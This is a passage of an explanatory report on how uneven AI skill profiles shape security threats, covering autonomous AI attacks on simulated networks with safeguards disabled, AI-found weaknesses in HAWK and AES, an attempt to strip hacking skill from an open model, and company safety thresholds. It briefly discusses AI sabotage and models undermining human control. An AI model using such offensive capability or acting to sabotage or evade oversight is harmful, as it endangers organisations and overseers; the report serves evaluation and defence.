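The purely digital route is 100 times as likely to succeed as the route that needs all three skills when the profile is uneven, but only about 1.2 times as likely when every skill is at 0.9. Levelling the skills without raising their average makes the combined route about 12 times as likely to succeed as before, a change that a company tracking only an AI's average score would miss.

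The most likely threat is not always the most harmful. If the combined route would do 1,000 times as much damage as the digital one, its expected harm is ten times as great, even though it is 100 times less likely under the uneven profile. The profile helps identify which defences people need soonest, but it is not enough to decide which dangers deserve the most effort overall.

If general progress or deliberate investment evens out AI systems' abilities, work on physical and biological threats can't wait until the systems are visibly good at physical tasks. Laboratories and public health services take years to change, but a weak skill can improve in months, as screen use and Claude's advanced mathematics did.

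### Tests of hacking ability

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI rates models on cybersecurity the way its SWE-ECI rates them on software. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 and recalculates the difficulty of every benchmark before rating the models. Like the other domain indices, the Cyber ECI can't show whether hacking ability is improving faster than other skills, but it can show a sudden jump by one model or one company's models pulling ahead.

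A threat model also needs to account for what a system can do against real defences. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

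GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this range is very probably higher. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker could afford many failed runs at that price.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But safeguards don't stop anyone who obtains a model without them, and many organisations have no security team watching their networks at night.

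Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the ranges, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

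### Weaknesses in cryptography

Many systems rely on cryptography to protect data even from attackers who can intercept it, so a weakness in it can affect many of them. Claude Mythos Preview had already found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. A company can fix such a mistake by changing the program, but a flaw in the mathematics is more serious because even a perfectly written program would be insecure.

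*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described a flaw of the second kind in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no existing system was at risk.

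The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on project management. A shortage of specialists used to limit who could attempt such work, but money may now limit it more.

In a second project, Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical and doesn't threaten the full cipher. At first the model's responses kept describing the problem as hopeless, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. This fits the general pattern in research, where models are better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one.

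Two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES result, which the model had found in a week. The HAWK result was much easier to check, since anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers a key. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same distinction in Cryptography Engineering (2026). Unfortunately, the results most useful to an attacker are often the easiest to check, because running an attack shows whether it works. If AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable results, it is likely to improve quickly at codebreaking.

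HAWK was only a candidate, but in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that America's new post-quantum standards are unaffected. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

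Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without the details. The companies' haste is some evidence that they are serious. So is the fact that two laboratories found them separately, which suggests that a third could. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

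These results show that the early threats extend beyond software in the narrow sense. Finding a flaw in HAWK required more mathematics than programming, and AI is about as far ahead in mathematics as in code. The profile that matters for security is strength at digital work that a computer can check, so "software-heavy" is a slightly misleading description of it.

### Removing hacking skill from a coding model

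If hacking were a separate skill, developers could sell a model that programs well but attacks badly. Moonshot tested this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training and traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

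Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, on an in-house test of exploiting flaws in real software. The figures for the other two models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
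| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking ability remained. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and models seem to gain that understanding from general coding practice.

The experiment can't show that the two skills are inseparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Maier concludes that the ability came from broad coding data without anyone deliberately training the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its exercises. Moonshot would also have to publish both versions' coding scores to show how much the removal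 reduced coding ability. The released model is still good at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

However, a model can have high benchmark scores and still lag at hacking, as Kimi K3 did. It scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reports that an independent test found its cyber abilities far behind theirs, and that a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI institutes also put it well behind on offensive tasks. Its successor had largely caught up three months later, after much more reinforcement learning, which suggests that the gap is hard to maintain in a model that keeps getting better at long coding tasks.

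An outside test supports this. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, even after the removal, Kimi matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. In July, the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi's result fits the July estimate. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the same delay applied to it, an open model of similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027, and nobody could recall that model or stop its users from removing its safeguards.

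Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. It also says its release doesn't extend what attackers can do, because it is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. That holds only for attackers who could have used the closed models freely. An open model three months behind is a large improvement for attackers whom the closed models' safeguards would have stopped.

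### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills, and they can check their own code before anyone attacks it. But finding faults one at a time is a weak defence, because an attacker may need only one that remains. If a program has 100 serious faults and a defender has a 95% chance of finding each, five will remain on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is 0.6%.

A formal proof is stronger because it can exclude a whole class of faults on every input it covers. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs apply to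 the compiled code that a computer runs, so they also cover mistakes the compiler makes when translating the program.

That is nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library, far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, trusted program checks every step, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up. The program rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again. Defenders can therefore use an AI they don't trust to write proofs, even one they suspect of sabotage.

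The checker doesn't verify that people have proved the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model restate one of the company's own programs in a formal language and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say this doesn't show whether the program is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing a specification that captures what the program should do, which takes judgement that AI is worse at.

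If a shop's website applies the same discount twice but never crashes, a proof that it can't crash won't reveal the fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such faults, which break a program's unwritten rules without triggering the signals that automatic tools rely on. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Proofs about programs also don't protect against flaws in the underlying cryptography, because a program can implement a weak method correctly.

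Timing may favour defenders in cryptography. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green observes that the world is already replacing its older cryptographic methods, so AI has become good at finding weaknesses just when people are choosing what to use next. This advantage depends on AI not breaking the new methods too, and on organisations installing them, which tends to be slower than inventing them. Similarly, a software fix that an AI writes in an hour may take a hospital months to test and install.

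### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would require extra precautions. They revise them often, but the 2025 versions from three leading companies show how differently they treat each kind of ability. The table simplifies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

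| Company | Cyber | Biological | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" for automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "critical" for breaking into many hardened systems without human help | "High" for helping people with basic training make known threats; "critical" for helping experts make dangerous new ones | "High" for matching a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher; "critical" for fully automated research |
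| Anthropic | No formal threshold, but a commitment to watch the risk | Helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons | Doing all the work of a junior remote researcher; a higher level for dramatically faster progress |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to attackers to add severe harm | Enough help to actors with modest resources to add severe harm | Substantially faster AI progress; a higher level for automating any research team |

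None of the three assumes an even profile, since a model can cross one threshold without crossing the others. The thresholds also differ in how much human help they allow for. The biological ones concern what a person could do with the model, so a model can reach them even if it can't do laboratory work. OpenAI's highest cyber level concerns a model acting without people. The same difference separates the digital route, which an AI could complete alone, from the combined route, where the danger comes mainly from AI and people working together.

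Models have so far reached the thresholds in the order the profile suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It is less clear whether models have reached the AI R&D thresholds, since METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

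Even with a separate threshold for each ability, a model could stay just below several of them and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. In the invented example, an AI that improved from 0.5 to 0.7 at persuasion and from 0.02 to 0.2 at physical work would become 14 times as likely to complete the combined route, perhaps without crossing any threshold. Developers also treat persuasion differently. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked abilities in April 2025.

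Thresholds for AI R&D are also a poor measure of sabotage risk. They are based on how much a model speeds up research, but damaging a project usually takes less skill than running it. A model that is good at engineering but mediocre at research could therefore pose a sabotage risk while still below the research threshold. Google DeepMind partly covers this case with separate levels for models that might be able to undermine human control.
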